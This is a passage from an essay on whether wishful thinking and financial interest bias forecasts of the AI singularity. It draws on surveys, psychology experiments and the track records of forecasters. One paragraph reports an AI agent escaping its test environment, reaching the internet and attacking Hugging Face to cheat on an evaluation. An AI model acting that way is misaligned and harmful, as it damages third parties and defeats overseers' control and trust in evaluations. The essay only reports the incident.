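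The people who compile a database can add to the bias. Kurzweil publicly bet Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. The original collection recorded Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but not Kapor's. It also included several predictions of seventy years from people who had apparently been asked to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". It counted the "within 70 years" answers as predictions and left out the rest.

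Surveys avoid some of this, since people can answer them without having anything exciting to say. When AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar people, about half the surveys gave dates about a decade later, and the other half gave roughly the same dates. AI researchers interviewed in one series gave a median of 2062, compared with 2051 for AI researchers who had made public statements.

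*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a poll taken at AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the workshop that founded the field. Only 2 percent of those who answered expected machines to match every aspect of human intelligence in 11 to 25 years, while 41 percent expected it to take more than fifty years. The audience included many prominent AI researchers, so the twenty-year delay may be partly a habit of people who publish predictions rather than of people who work on AI.

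Surveys of researchers have their own bias, because optimists are more likely to enter a field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this effect amounts to decades and expects it to be strongest among AGI researchers. The median prediction from AGI researchers since 2000 was 2033, eighteen years earlier than the median from other AI researchers. Selection bias could explain this gap, but so could AGI researchers knowing more about the prospects of their own work.

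The loose version of the law is nearly useless as evidence of wishful thinking, because people who expect AI to arrive after their deaths have less reason to write about it. Published dates could therefore fall mostly within the predictors' lifetimes even if nobody's hopes had influenced their beliefs. If Kelly had found nine predictions in ten within the predictor's lifetime, instead of half, he would still have had to rule out this selection effect.

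A lifetime is a natural unit for thinking about the future, and sceptics use it too. A date tied to the forecaster's own death can therefore express doubt as well as hope. In *predictions scorecard*, Brooks labels some of his forecasts "Not In My Lifetime", which he defines as after 2049.

### Predictions since 2020

Nobody appears to have repeated the lifespan test on published predictions made since 2020. Such predictions are available, for example in *2025 in ai predictions*, a collection of recent forecasts on the discussion site LessWrong, but someone would have to add the predictors' ages. The closest substitutes are two surveys, which avoid the problem of relying on people who volunteer their views.

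Zhang and colleagues ran the earlier survey, collecting most of their answers in late 2019. They invited everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 289 researchers gave usable forecasts of human-level AI. They used years since a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for age. Researchers who had graduated longer ago gave slightly earlier dates, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

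The survey also allows a more direct check on hope, which AI Impacts had suggested. Respondents who expected AI to be good for humanity did not expect it significantly sooner than others did. In the fullest analysis, only the form of the question, which asked for either a year or a probability, clearly affected the dates. Zhang and colleagues caution that even this result would not survive a correction for the number of factors they tested.

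The other survey is more recent and covers the general public. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 Swedes in 2024 whether they expected each of six possible effects of AI and, if so, how soon. Older people gave earlier dates for two of the six, but not for the ones we would expect if they wished to be saved.

| Expected effect of AI | Correlation between age and expected wait |
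| --- | --- |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | −0.19 |
| Large rise in unemployment | −0.13 |
| Machines able to do every job as well as people | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Major medical breakthroughs | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Democracy gets much worse | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Much higher living standards | −0.04 (not significant) |

The link between predicted dates and the predictor's lifespan was clearest for machines that nobody can control. If hope led people to predict earlier dates, the link should have been clearest for medical breakthroughs, which might keep an older person alive. Kelly's other explanation, that people struggle to picture the world after their own death, fits this result better because it applies to bad events as much as to good ones. However, all the correlations are weak, and only about a third of the respondents expected uncontrollable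 machines at all.

Forecasts have changed too quickly for a lifespan rule or a standard delay to explain. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that over five years expert forecasts of AGI moved from the middle of the century towards the near term. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected wait for AGI fell from fifty years to five. Under a lifespan rule, each forecaster's date would have stayed the same, and under a standard delay it would have moved five years later. Progress in AI is the obvious cause, although forecasters may also have copied one another.

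Waits this short make the old test much less useful. Nearly everyone who predicts an event within five years can expect to live to see it, whatever they hope for, and anyone in middle age can expect to live well past it. Repeating the test would be more informative with predictions of events that are still decades away and might save the predictor from death, such as the copying of minds that Maes asked about in 1993.

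## Hope, fear and money as influences on forecasts

Comparing forecasters' ages with their predicted dates can show whether the two are correlated, but not whether hope caused the correlation. Psychologists can test for a cause more directly by randomly assigning people a stake in the outcome. Suppose half the people in an experiment gain money if a red card is drawn and the other half lose money. If the first group thinks red is more likely than the second group does, the stakes must have caused the difference, since both groups saw the same pack.

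### Cards, beads and share prices

In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995) tested whether people judge an outcome more likely when they want it, and found almost no effect. In the first four experiments, people looked at a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads and estimated the chance of drawing one of the colours. Those who would gain if that colour was drawn did not rate it as more likely than those who would lose. Other participants read stories about rivals, such as two firms bidding for a contract. Details that made one firm more appealing did not raise its judged chances, and offering readers a prize if that firm won raised them only slightly. In the last experiment, people estimated the chance that the Dow Jones share index would move more than 20 points in a week. Estimates did not differ between those who would win a lottery ticket if it did and those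 who would win one if it didn't.

Other psychologists have found much larger effects, and the difference seems to depend on what they asked participants for. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) pooled the experiments that had varied what people wanted.

| Event | What people had to give | Effect of wanting the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Card draws and other games of chance | A prediction of what would happen | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times higher |
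| Card draws and other games of chance | A probability or level of confidence | 0.01 standard deviations |
| Contests and other events not decided by pure chance | A probability | 0.20 standard deviations |

The first effect is substantial. If 40 percent of people predict a marked card when drawing it would cost them money, about 60 percent predict it when drawing it would win them money. The second effect is practically zero. The third is small by the usual standards of psychology and comes from only five experiments, with very mixed results.

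People who know that half the cards are marked can answer "50 percent" when asked for the chance that the next card is marked. If they must say whether it will be marked, they have to guess, and they guess the outcome they want. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues tested this explanation in five experiments and found support for it (*The desirability bias in predictions*, 2010). A forecaster who has to name a single year for the singularity is in a similar position. His evidence may fit any year between 2035 and 2080 about equally well, and he could pick the year he hopes for without changing his view of the evidence.

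Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that desire mainly affects which evidence comes to mind, and that people given a fixed body of evidence judge it much the same whatever they want. One experiment in Krizan and Windschitl's review fits this idea. Participants would receive $15 if a particular person won a contest at estimating numbers of dots. They showed no bias before the contest, but after learning who had won the first of ten rounds, they gave that result more weight when it favored the person they wanted to win.

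An apparent effect of desire on a forecast can have another cause. In *Predicting World Cup Results*, Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008) promised people money if a randomly chosen football team won its next match, and the promise raised the team's judged chances. But those chances rose by about as much when the experimenters offered no money and only described the team as being of special interest. Paying attention to an outcome may be enough to make it seem likelier. If so, people who have spent their careers thinking about the singularity may overestimate its chances, whether they hope for it or dread it.

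### Fans and voters

The wish to win a few dollars on a bead may be too weak to bias anyone. Outside the laboratory, people with strong preferences usually expect to get what they want. In 1932, 93 percent of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win the American presidency, and 73 percent of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. However, these figures don't show whether the preference or the expectation came first, since some voters may have come to support Roosevelt because he looked likely to win.

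Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, followed 386 American football fans through a 17-week season. The fans predicted a win for their favourite team 69 percent of the time, though their teams won half their games. After the researchers allowed for each team's strength and how much each fan knew about it, fans were still 16 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite. Fans were also more optimistic about a game when they said they badly wanted their team to win.

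As the season went on, the fans learned from the weekly results and got better at telling which games their team would win. But they were as biased after four months as after four weeks, despite small payments for accuracy and a public table of everyone's earnings.

Fans who predict a win for their own team seem to believe it, rather than just being loyal. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, offered 770 fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting one game. Among fans whose own team was playing, 81 percent of those offered $5 and 76 percent of those offered $50 predicted that it would win, a difference small enough to be chance. The 313 people who passed a strict test of whether they believed their own prediction were also biased. Pooled laboratory studies of card games show a similar pattern, with an odds ratio of 2.31 when nobody stressed accuracy and 2.09 when the experimenters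 paid for it or asked for it.

People's preferences also influence their election forecasts. Krizan, Miller and Johar (2010), in *Wishful Thinking in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, questioned uncommitted young voters four times in the month before polling day. The voters' preferences shaped their later expectations, but not the reverse. Miller, Wang and colleagues, in *Citizen Forecasts of the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, asked more than 19,000 people for probabilities and found that supporters of each candidate tilted their forecasts in his favour. The two sides' errors cancelled out, and the average forecast was highly accurate.

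### Threats

Nearly all the laboratory studies offered people something to gain, although much real wishful thinking seems to be about things people fear. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, had people identify patterns on a screen. One of the two patterns meant that a mild electric shock, or in other experiments a loss of money, might follow within eight seconds. Answers could not affect the shock, and accurate ones earned a bonus. People were still worse at recognising the threatening pattern, and the effect grew as the patterns became harder to make out. When the researchers described the same sums as gains instead of losses, people leaned towards pessimism.

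Raising the bonus as much as 200-fold made no difference to wishful thinking in three of the experiments. In a fourth, where people could study the pattern for as long as they liked, it reduced wishful thinking only among those who used the extra time to see the pattern better. Larger bonuses apparently reduce wishful thinking when they lead people to gather better evidence.

If singularity forecasters behave like these participants, the likely bias is denial by people who dread the singularity. That would push forecast dates later, whereas critics of Kurzweil suspect that bias pushes them earlier.

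### When the outcome is decades away

None of these experiments lasted longer than a football season, and a bias of 16 percentage points in predicting a game can't be converted into a number of years. Still, desire should distort long forecasts more than short ones. Krizan and Windschitl argue that predictions should be less prone to bias than most judgements, because people know that events may soon prove them wrong, but someone forecasting a singularity in 2045 has little reason to fear that. The evidence is also far more ambiguous than a deck of cards, and the wish may be much stronger than a wish for $15.

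The most relevant direct evidence comes from Delphi studies, in which experts forecast in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between them. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, analysed six. The experts consistently gave desirable developments higher probabilities than neutral ones, and undesirable developments lower probabilities. Further rounds reduced the gap but did not always remove it. (Nobody assigned these wishes at random, so some experts may have come to want what they already expected.)

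Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, examined two large Delphi studies of technology, one from Germany in 1993 and one from Austria in 1998. The more expert people considered themselves, the more optimistic they were, and top experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government. Tichy attributes this to specialists being personally involved and underestimating how hard it is to turn an invention into a product that people use. The finding is a good reason to give less weight to what company leaders say about their own technology, though it concerns technologies in general and not AI.

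The survey evidence for AI itself is weaker than this would suggest. Among the researchers Zhang and colleagues surveyed, those who were more optimistic about AI's effects did not give significantly earlier dates. A survey of that size could have missed a real but modest effect, but if hope largely determined the dates, some effect should have been visible.

We also can't count on errors to cancel out as they did in the election, because that required many supporters on both sides, and published AI predictions come disproportionately from enthusiasts. Ecken and colleagues give the same warning about panels whose members all want the same outcome.

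### What Kurzweil hopes for

Kurzweil has been open about his hopes. His father Fredric, a composer and conductor, died of heart disease in 1970 at 58, when Ray was 22. Kurzweil kept his father's letters, music and photographs, and in the documentary *Transcendent Man* (2009) he spoke of using them to bring back something like him. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* he describes talking to a first attempt, a chatbot that answers with his father's written words.

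Ray Kurzweil hopes not to die. *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), a health guide he wrote with the physician Terry Grossman, is subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. In 2005 he reported taking 250 pills a day. He plans to stay alive until medicine adds at least a year to his life expectancy every year. In his 2024 book he expected careful, well-informed people to reach that point around 2030, when he would be 82.

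A critic who suspects wishful thinking should therefore examine that medical forecast most closely, because Kurzweil doesn't need the singularity to arrive in his natural lifetime if medicine can keep him alive until it does. Hope would explain why he kept the 2045 date after the price calculation behind it had failed, but so would an author's ordinary reluctance to withdraw his most famous prediction.

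### The rapture for nerds

The wish to escape death and meet lost relatives again is also common in religion. John Horgan, a science journalist, called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" in *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), and quoted the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase for it, "the rapture for nerds".

*Apocalyptic AI* (2010), by the scholar of religion Robert Geraci, compares the books of Kurzweil and Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. The ancient writers were unhappy with a world of suffering and decay, expected a perfect one to replace it soon, and believed that people would enter it in new and better bodies. Geraci finds the same pattern in Kurzweil and Moravec, with minds copied into machines in place of resurrected bodies. *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), by the philosopher John Gray, treats Kurzweil as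 a successor to the Victorian investigators of séances and the Bolsheviks who hoped to abolish death, all of whom looked to science for what religion had once promised.

Kurzweil replied to this sort of criticism in *The Singularity Is Near*. He wrote that he had not been looking for a substitute for faith, and that he began to track technology trends because an inventor needs to know what parts will be available when his product is ready. He also points to the data on computing. We have only his word for his motives, but the data are a proper answer because, unlike the claims of ancient prophets, they include price series that a sceptic can extend to test whether the trend holds.

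The comparison with religious prophecy is more useful as a warning that people may defend a date once they are attached to it. The American preacher William Miller convinced thousands of people that Christ would return by 1844. When nothing visible happened on the final date, 22 October, some of his followers concluded that the date had been right and the event had taken place in heaven. A forecaster could defend a failed date for the singularity in the same way, by redefining "singularity". Similar hopes do not make two predictions equally false, though. For example, people prayed for centuries for protection from smallpox, and a vaccine eventually provided it.

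### The singularity as an announcement

In 2026 several people who build and sell AI stopped predicting the singularity and declared that it had begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects their statements. Elon Musk, whose companies include an AI developer, said in January that "we have entered the singularity". He said so again in July, in reply to a post about recent advances in AI, and did not define the term either time.

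An agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. A few days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". For *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put the claim to Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group, who replied that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. These models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

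Altman might not disagree, because he means something milder by the singularity. *The Gentle Singularity*, his blog post from June 2025, describes a gradual change in which each new ability soon becomes routine. A singularity of this kind can begin while people are in charge and daily life feels normal. Like Kurzweil, Altman has an obvious stake. He runs a company whose value depends on the technology, and he told the podcast that he had been waiting for this all his life and expected it to be "hugely positive".

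On 19 August, Primack and Lawler (2026), in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*, reported on a letter to investors from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the online payments company Stripe. The Collisons dated the singularity to 1 January and said that the company had been operating on that basis ever since, though they admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". According to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *Stripe 拒絕 IPO 策略*, the company meant a large change in long-term trends, such as a marked rise in the rate at which people start companies.

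Kahn reports that incorporations through Stripe's service for new firms more than doubled and that sign-ups rose 50 percent in a year, the largest jump Stripe had seen. The typical business that joined in 2026 was also earning 50 percent more than the 2025 newcomers had at the same stage. Some of this could reflect Stripe's popularity, but census data show a 20 percent rise in one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. That looks like a real change in how people start businesses, but a modest one to call a singularity.

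The letter also served Stripe's interests. In it, Stripe used the singularity to justify staying off the stock market, where it would have to publish its accounts and its founders might lose some control. 林 notes that the technology site The Decoder suggested this argument might be a pretext. Stripe was also buying OpenRouter, a service that directs customers' requests to different AI models, for $7.5 billion according to Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* (2026). Investors are more likely to approve of such a price if they think the singularity has begun.

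Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the most careful case in a lecture to economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October, which he published as *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026). He defined the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and said that convincing evidence of its start had appeared that year. His examples included AI solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. He also said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years, which is relevant to whether AI is speeding up its own development.

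Clark told his readers that he both narrates what is happening in AI and helps to cause it, and that he tries to be clear about his own culpability. This disclosure helps readers take his interest into account, but does not remove it. They don't need to do so for his mathematical examples, because outsiders can check a proof. When he went from those examples to forecasting faster progress across science as a whole, his readers relied more on his judgement.

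Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has as large a commercial stake as any of them but used milder words. He said on a Stanford podcast that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", which suggests that most of the change is still to come.

These statements set very different standards from the older ones.

| Year | Speaker | What has to happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1993 | Vinge | Minds greater than ours drive progress, and our models of the future stop working |
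| 2005 | Kurzweil | People merge with machines, and each year's new computers have a billion times the capacity of all human brains |
| 2025 | Altman | AI keeps improving, and people get used to it |
| 2026 | Stripe | Long-term trends, such as the founding of companies, bend sharply |
| 2026 | Clark | AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep up |

Clark quoted Vinge at length, and his version of the singularity is the closest to Vinge's. But Vinge chose the word because prediction would fail, so an event that a company can budget for is not yet the singularity he had in mind. Clark went on to tell the IMF what to expect, and Stripe planned acquisitions around the event.

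AI has advanced even as definitions of the singularity have loosened. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers generated by an unreleased model, covering more than 370 open problems, and Kahn found some mathematicians in something like mourning. An honest observer in 1993 might well have accepted the papers as a sign of what Vinge was describing, and 2026 falls within his range of dates. But people can now agree that "the singularity has begun" without settling any factual dispute. This doesn't confirm Kurzweil's forecast either, since his own definition puts the singularity nineteen years away.

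### People who forecast what they fear

Many people who dread the singularity expect it just as soon as those who hope for it, which suggests that hope didn't produce the early dates. In his paper, Vinge gave human extinction as one possible result and still expected the singularity within about thirty-five years. Good had written that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but in a 1998 biographical note he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to hasten the singularity. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be kind, and he has spent most of his career since trying to prevent a disaster.

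Daniel Kokotajlo was willing to give up money to be free to warn about AI. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, expecting to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take them. He then led the writing of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years and, in one of two endings, kills everyone. Neither hope nor greed naturally explains that forecast.

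Fear might also influence forecasts. The experiments with electric shocks suggest that frightened people underrate a threat, but eight seconds of anxiety is not much like a career spent on one danger. The World Cup study suggests that close attention alone can make an outcome seem more likely. People who warn of a danger for a living also benefit if it seems near, because donors and journalists lose interest in distant dangers. Forecasts of dreaded outcomes are a good counterexample to the theory that people forecast what they want, but dreading an outcome doesn't make a forecaster impartial.

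Some company leaders have asked for a slowdown, which seems to go against their interests. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. But he had founded his own AI company, xAI, that same month, and a pause would have given it time to catch up. Critics also see self-interest in other warnings from the industry, since calling a product dangerous is a way of calling it powerful. Some even dismissed the attack on Hugging Face as a marketing stunt. But critics who treat both optimism and alarm as hype can explain away anything the companies say, so they can't learn from it whether the companies are right.

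Sceptics also have hopes and interests that could influence their forecasts. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter long doubted that machines would soon match human minds. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), his former student Melanie Mitchell describes a meeting at Google where he told the engineers that their progress terrified him. He feared that human creativity might be easy to mechanise, so that a small chip could do what he most admired in Chopin. Hofstadter was unusually frank about this fear, but plenty of other people would prefer their skills to stay rare. A mathematician who assured colleagues in 2024 that machines were decades from serious research had an obvious reason to hope so. Modis has a professional interest in predicting that growth will level off, because he has built his career on S-curves.

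### When a motive counts as evidence

Nearly everyone in the dispute has a motive, so disbelieving people with motives would mean rejecting nearly every forecast, including the forecast that little will change. It would also be bad logic, as C. S. Lewis explained in *Bulverism*, an essay from the 1940s. His example is a man who believes he has a large balance at the bank. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, someone has to check the accounts, because studying the man's psychology can't settle it. His wishes matter only if the sum is wrong, in which case they may help explain how he made the mistake.

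Sigmund Freud, who readily traced beliefs to wishes, called a belief an illusion when a wish was prominent among its causes. But he added in *The Future of an Illusion* (1927) that an illusion need not be false. A poor girl may dream that a prince will marry her, and occasionally one does. Concluding that a belief is false because of its origin is the genetic fallacy, even when the account of that origin is correct.

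When the only evidence for a claim is someone's word, though, we need to know how likely they would be to make it if it were false, and their motives affect that.

Suppose we think there is a 20 percent chance that human-level AI will arrive within five years. An independent observer would say "soon" 60 percent of the time if this were true and 10 percent of the time if it were false. An executive with shares to sell would say "soon" 90 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent if it were false. These figures are invented, but the result doesn't depend on their exact values. After hearing one of the two speak, we should put the chance at:

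| Speaker | Says "soon" | Says "not soon" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent observer | 60% | 10% |
| Executive with shares to sell | 22% | 11% |

An executive's prediction that the singularity will come soon is weak evidence, because he would probably say so even if it were false. It should still make us think an early singularity slightly more likely, not less. If he says the singularity will not come soon, we should take him almost as seriously as an independent observer, because he is speaking against his own interest.

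By this reasoning, Musk's one-line announcements deserve very little weight, and Clark's mathematical examples deserve the same weight as if a stranger had listed them. Most forecasts fall between the two, combining evidence that anyone can inspect with judgement that we have to take on trust.

If desire mainly affects which evidence a forecaster thinks of, a reader who distrusts him should check what he left out as well as his arithmetic. Kurzweil's price chart leaves out budgets and training methods. Including them would have pointed to an earlier date, so hope for an early date doesn't explain why he left them out.

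## How earlier forecasts and expert surveys turned out

Even if readers can't tell how much hope has influenced a forecaster, they can check how the forecaster's earlier predictions turned out. The fair way to compare enthusiasts with sceptics is to grade only claims about events that anyone would recognise. A claim is wrong if the event doesn't happen by the predicted date, or if it happens after the forecaster ruled it out.

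Both optimists and skeptics about AI made wrong predictions about computer chess. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone, because playing that well would take general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kurzweil had written in the 1980s that a computer would do it by 1998, a much closer prediction.

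### Good, Simon, Moravec and Vinge

Good's forecast for the twentieth century failed, but he had only called it more probable than not, and anyone who says that should expect to be wrong fairly often. Simon was bolder, writing in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In 1985 they were still far from that.

Moravec's hardware forecast came true. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated that matching the brain would take 10¹³ calculations a second, and he expected a $10 million computer to reach that speed before 2010. In 2008 IBM's Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million, passed 10¹⁵. At that price, $10 million bought about ten times the speed he had forecast. But no machine of 2010 had anything like human intelligence. By the time he published *Robot* in 1999, he had raised his estimate for the brain tenfold and was predicting human-level AI by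 2040, a date that has not yet passed.

Vinge's forecast that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030 also cannot be fully judged yet. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, which was the easier part to predict, and the range ends in four years.

### Two ways of grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil made many more predictions that can be checked. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019 and later years in hundreds of short statements. He graded the predictions for 2009 himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Armstrong, who had collected predictions of human-level AI with Sotala, was dissatisfied with the existing ratings and asked volunteers to grade the same predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports the results. Armstrong repeated the exercise when the 2019 predictions came due.

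| Predictions for | Marked by | Right or mostly right | Undecided or partly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | A separate group of volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Much of the gap comes from how generously the markers read vague statements. Kurzweil had written that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and wore small music players as pins. He also marked some predictions that were only a few years late as "essentially correct", arguing that his book had made predictions for whole decades.

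The markers also had to decide what counted as one prediction. Kurzweil counted 147 in the text for 2009, and Armstrong counted 172. One passage predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel, with local roads still mostly conventional. Armstrong's list split this into two predictions, so a volunteer could mark the first false and the second true. When passages are split this way, a forecaster can improve his score by mentioning what won't change.

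We can't score Kurzweil precisely, and the two groups of volunteers differed by twelve points, but both gave him less than half the score he gave himself. Armstrong still thought 30 percent was much better than chance, given how specific many of the predictions were. He may be right, but nobody asked other well-informed people in 1999 to predict the same things, so we have nothing to compare his score with.

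The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five of the 105 statements about 2019. They marked all five false, and all five concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eye. *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores* lists the averages for the full set. The statement with the best average was that society would still have a human underclass. Two of the failed predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, came true a few months late because of the pandemic, not for any reason in Kurzweil's theory of technology.

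One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software, such as speech recognition and machine translation. If that pattern holds, his prediction of human-level AI by 2029 deserves more trust than his predictions about medicine or about people merging with machines by 2045. His hope of escaping death depends on the predictions about medicine and merging with machines.

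### What sceptics said machines would not do

Some of the best-known sceptical arguments contain no testable forecast. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer could answer questions in perfect Chinese without understanding a word, so no performance by a machine could prove him wrong. Another philosopher, Hubert Dreyfus, wrote in 1965 that chess programs still played badly. When one beat him two years later, he replied that he had only described the programs of the time. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines both men's claims alongside those of the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, who had hoped for a significant advance in one summer. It concludes that experts of every kind tend to be overconfident. However, Dreyfus's broader claim that the rule-following programs of the 1960s would not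 lead to general intelligence held up for decades, while the dates that enthusiasts had predicted passed.

Other sceptics named specific tasks that they thought computers would not manage soon, or ever, and several of those claims have failed. Hut, the astrophysicist who warned against taking singularities literally, told the New York Times in 1997 that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because he thought no text explains this. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

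In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would reliably earn top marks on his exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A on one that March. Caplan had not lost a public bet before, but his good record on other subjects did not carry over to this forecast.

In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed five things he predicted AI would not do by 2029. One was translating proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, which AI systems now do for research-level mathematics. Another was working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and that prediction has three years left.

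Brooks has the most systematic record of any sceptic. In January 2018 he published predictions with dates running to 2050, and a year later he began marking them annually in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks 2019). He predicted that no chatbot would be able to follow a long conversation without lapsing into obvious patterns before 2023, which was almost exactly right. He also predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would take passengers wherever they liked, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo was doing this in San Francisco by 2024, eight years before Brooks's date, although he stresses that remote staff still help its cars out of difficulty. Musk's 2019 promise of a million driverless Teslas for 2020 was much less accurate.

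These examples can't give a failure rate, because people repeat confident denials that turned out wrong and forget the ones that held. A claim that something will never happen is also harder to defend than a forecast with a date, because it can fail at any time and no date can confirm it. The sceptics' record can therefore only get worse as AI improves. Even so, most of the sceptics' failures here came after 2015 and most of the enthusiasts' came before 2000. A rule such as "enthusiasts are always too early" would have worked well for forecasts made in the 1960s and badly for forecasts made in the 2020s. Modis, a sceptic who used a formula, was right about AIDS deaths and wrong about internet users and computer chips.

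### Fifty years of asking researchers

Surveys avoid the problem of picking famous forecasts, because researchers decide whom to ask before they know the answers. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most participants in Michie's 1972 poll expected something like human-level AI to take fifty years or more. That estimate looks sound now. Seven years before the poll, Simon had predicted that such AI would arrive within twenty years. In later surveys, participants gave the year by which they thought AI had a 50 percent chance of arriving.

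| Survey | Who answered | Year with a 50% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | 2040 to 2050 |
| 2016 | Machine-learning researchers | 2061 |
| 2019 | Machine-learning researchers | 2060 |
| 2022 | Machine-learning researchers | 2060 |
| 2023 | AI researchers in a wider range of fields | 2047 |

Vincent Müller and the philosopher Nick Bostrom describe their 2012–13 survey in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Their respondents also gave a 90 percent chance that machines would be able to do most jobs as well as a typical person by 2075. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the hundred most cited AI researchers. The largest group, 72 people, came from an AGI conference, whose attendees might be inclined to expect AGI early. Surveys from 2016 on, except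 that of Zhang and colleagues in 2019, asked about a harder goal, machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. So the later dates given in surveys after 2013 do not show that researchers had become more pessimistic.

Walsh also polled readers of an article about a program that had beaten professional poker players. Their median forecast was 2039, much earlier than the experts'. People who have just read about an AI success may not judge future progress well, but nobody knows yet which group was closer.

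Oren Etzioni, who then ran an AI institute in Seattle, also objected to the Müller and Bostrom survey. In 2016 he polled senior members of the main American AI society and got 80 replies. None of them expected superintelligence within ten years, and more than nine in ten put it over 25 years away or answered "never". The ten years passed this autumn without a superintelligence, so that part of their forecast was right. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural networks, was one of those who replied. In 2023 he said he used to think superintelligence was thirty to fifty years away or more, but no longer did.

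*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 replied. The survey also asked about particular tasks, and the researchers thought that AI would probably be able to write a good high-school essay by 2026. ChatGPT could do that by the end of 2022.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading venues. Their boldest-looking task forecasts were that AI would take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals and 27 years to solve long-standing open problems. AI did both within three years, as the papers that OpenAI published in October show. These researchers worked in the field and had no obvious reason to want slow progress, so their error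 is hard to explain as wishful thinking.

### One question, two answers

Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 2061 as the date when machines would outperform people at every task. The date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys, so researchers were responding to something they had seen. But Grace and colleagues also repeated 32 questions about particular tasks, and those dates moved earlier by only one year on average, with eleven moving later. Most of these tasks were already forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move, but that doesn't seem enough to explain the difference. If researchers had worked out when AI would do everything from when it would do each task, the two forecasts should have stayed closer together.

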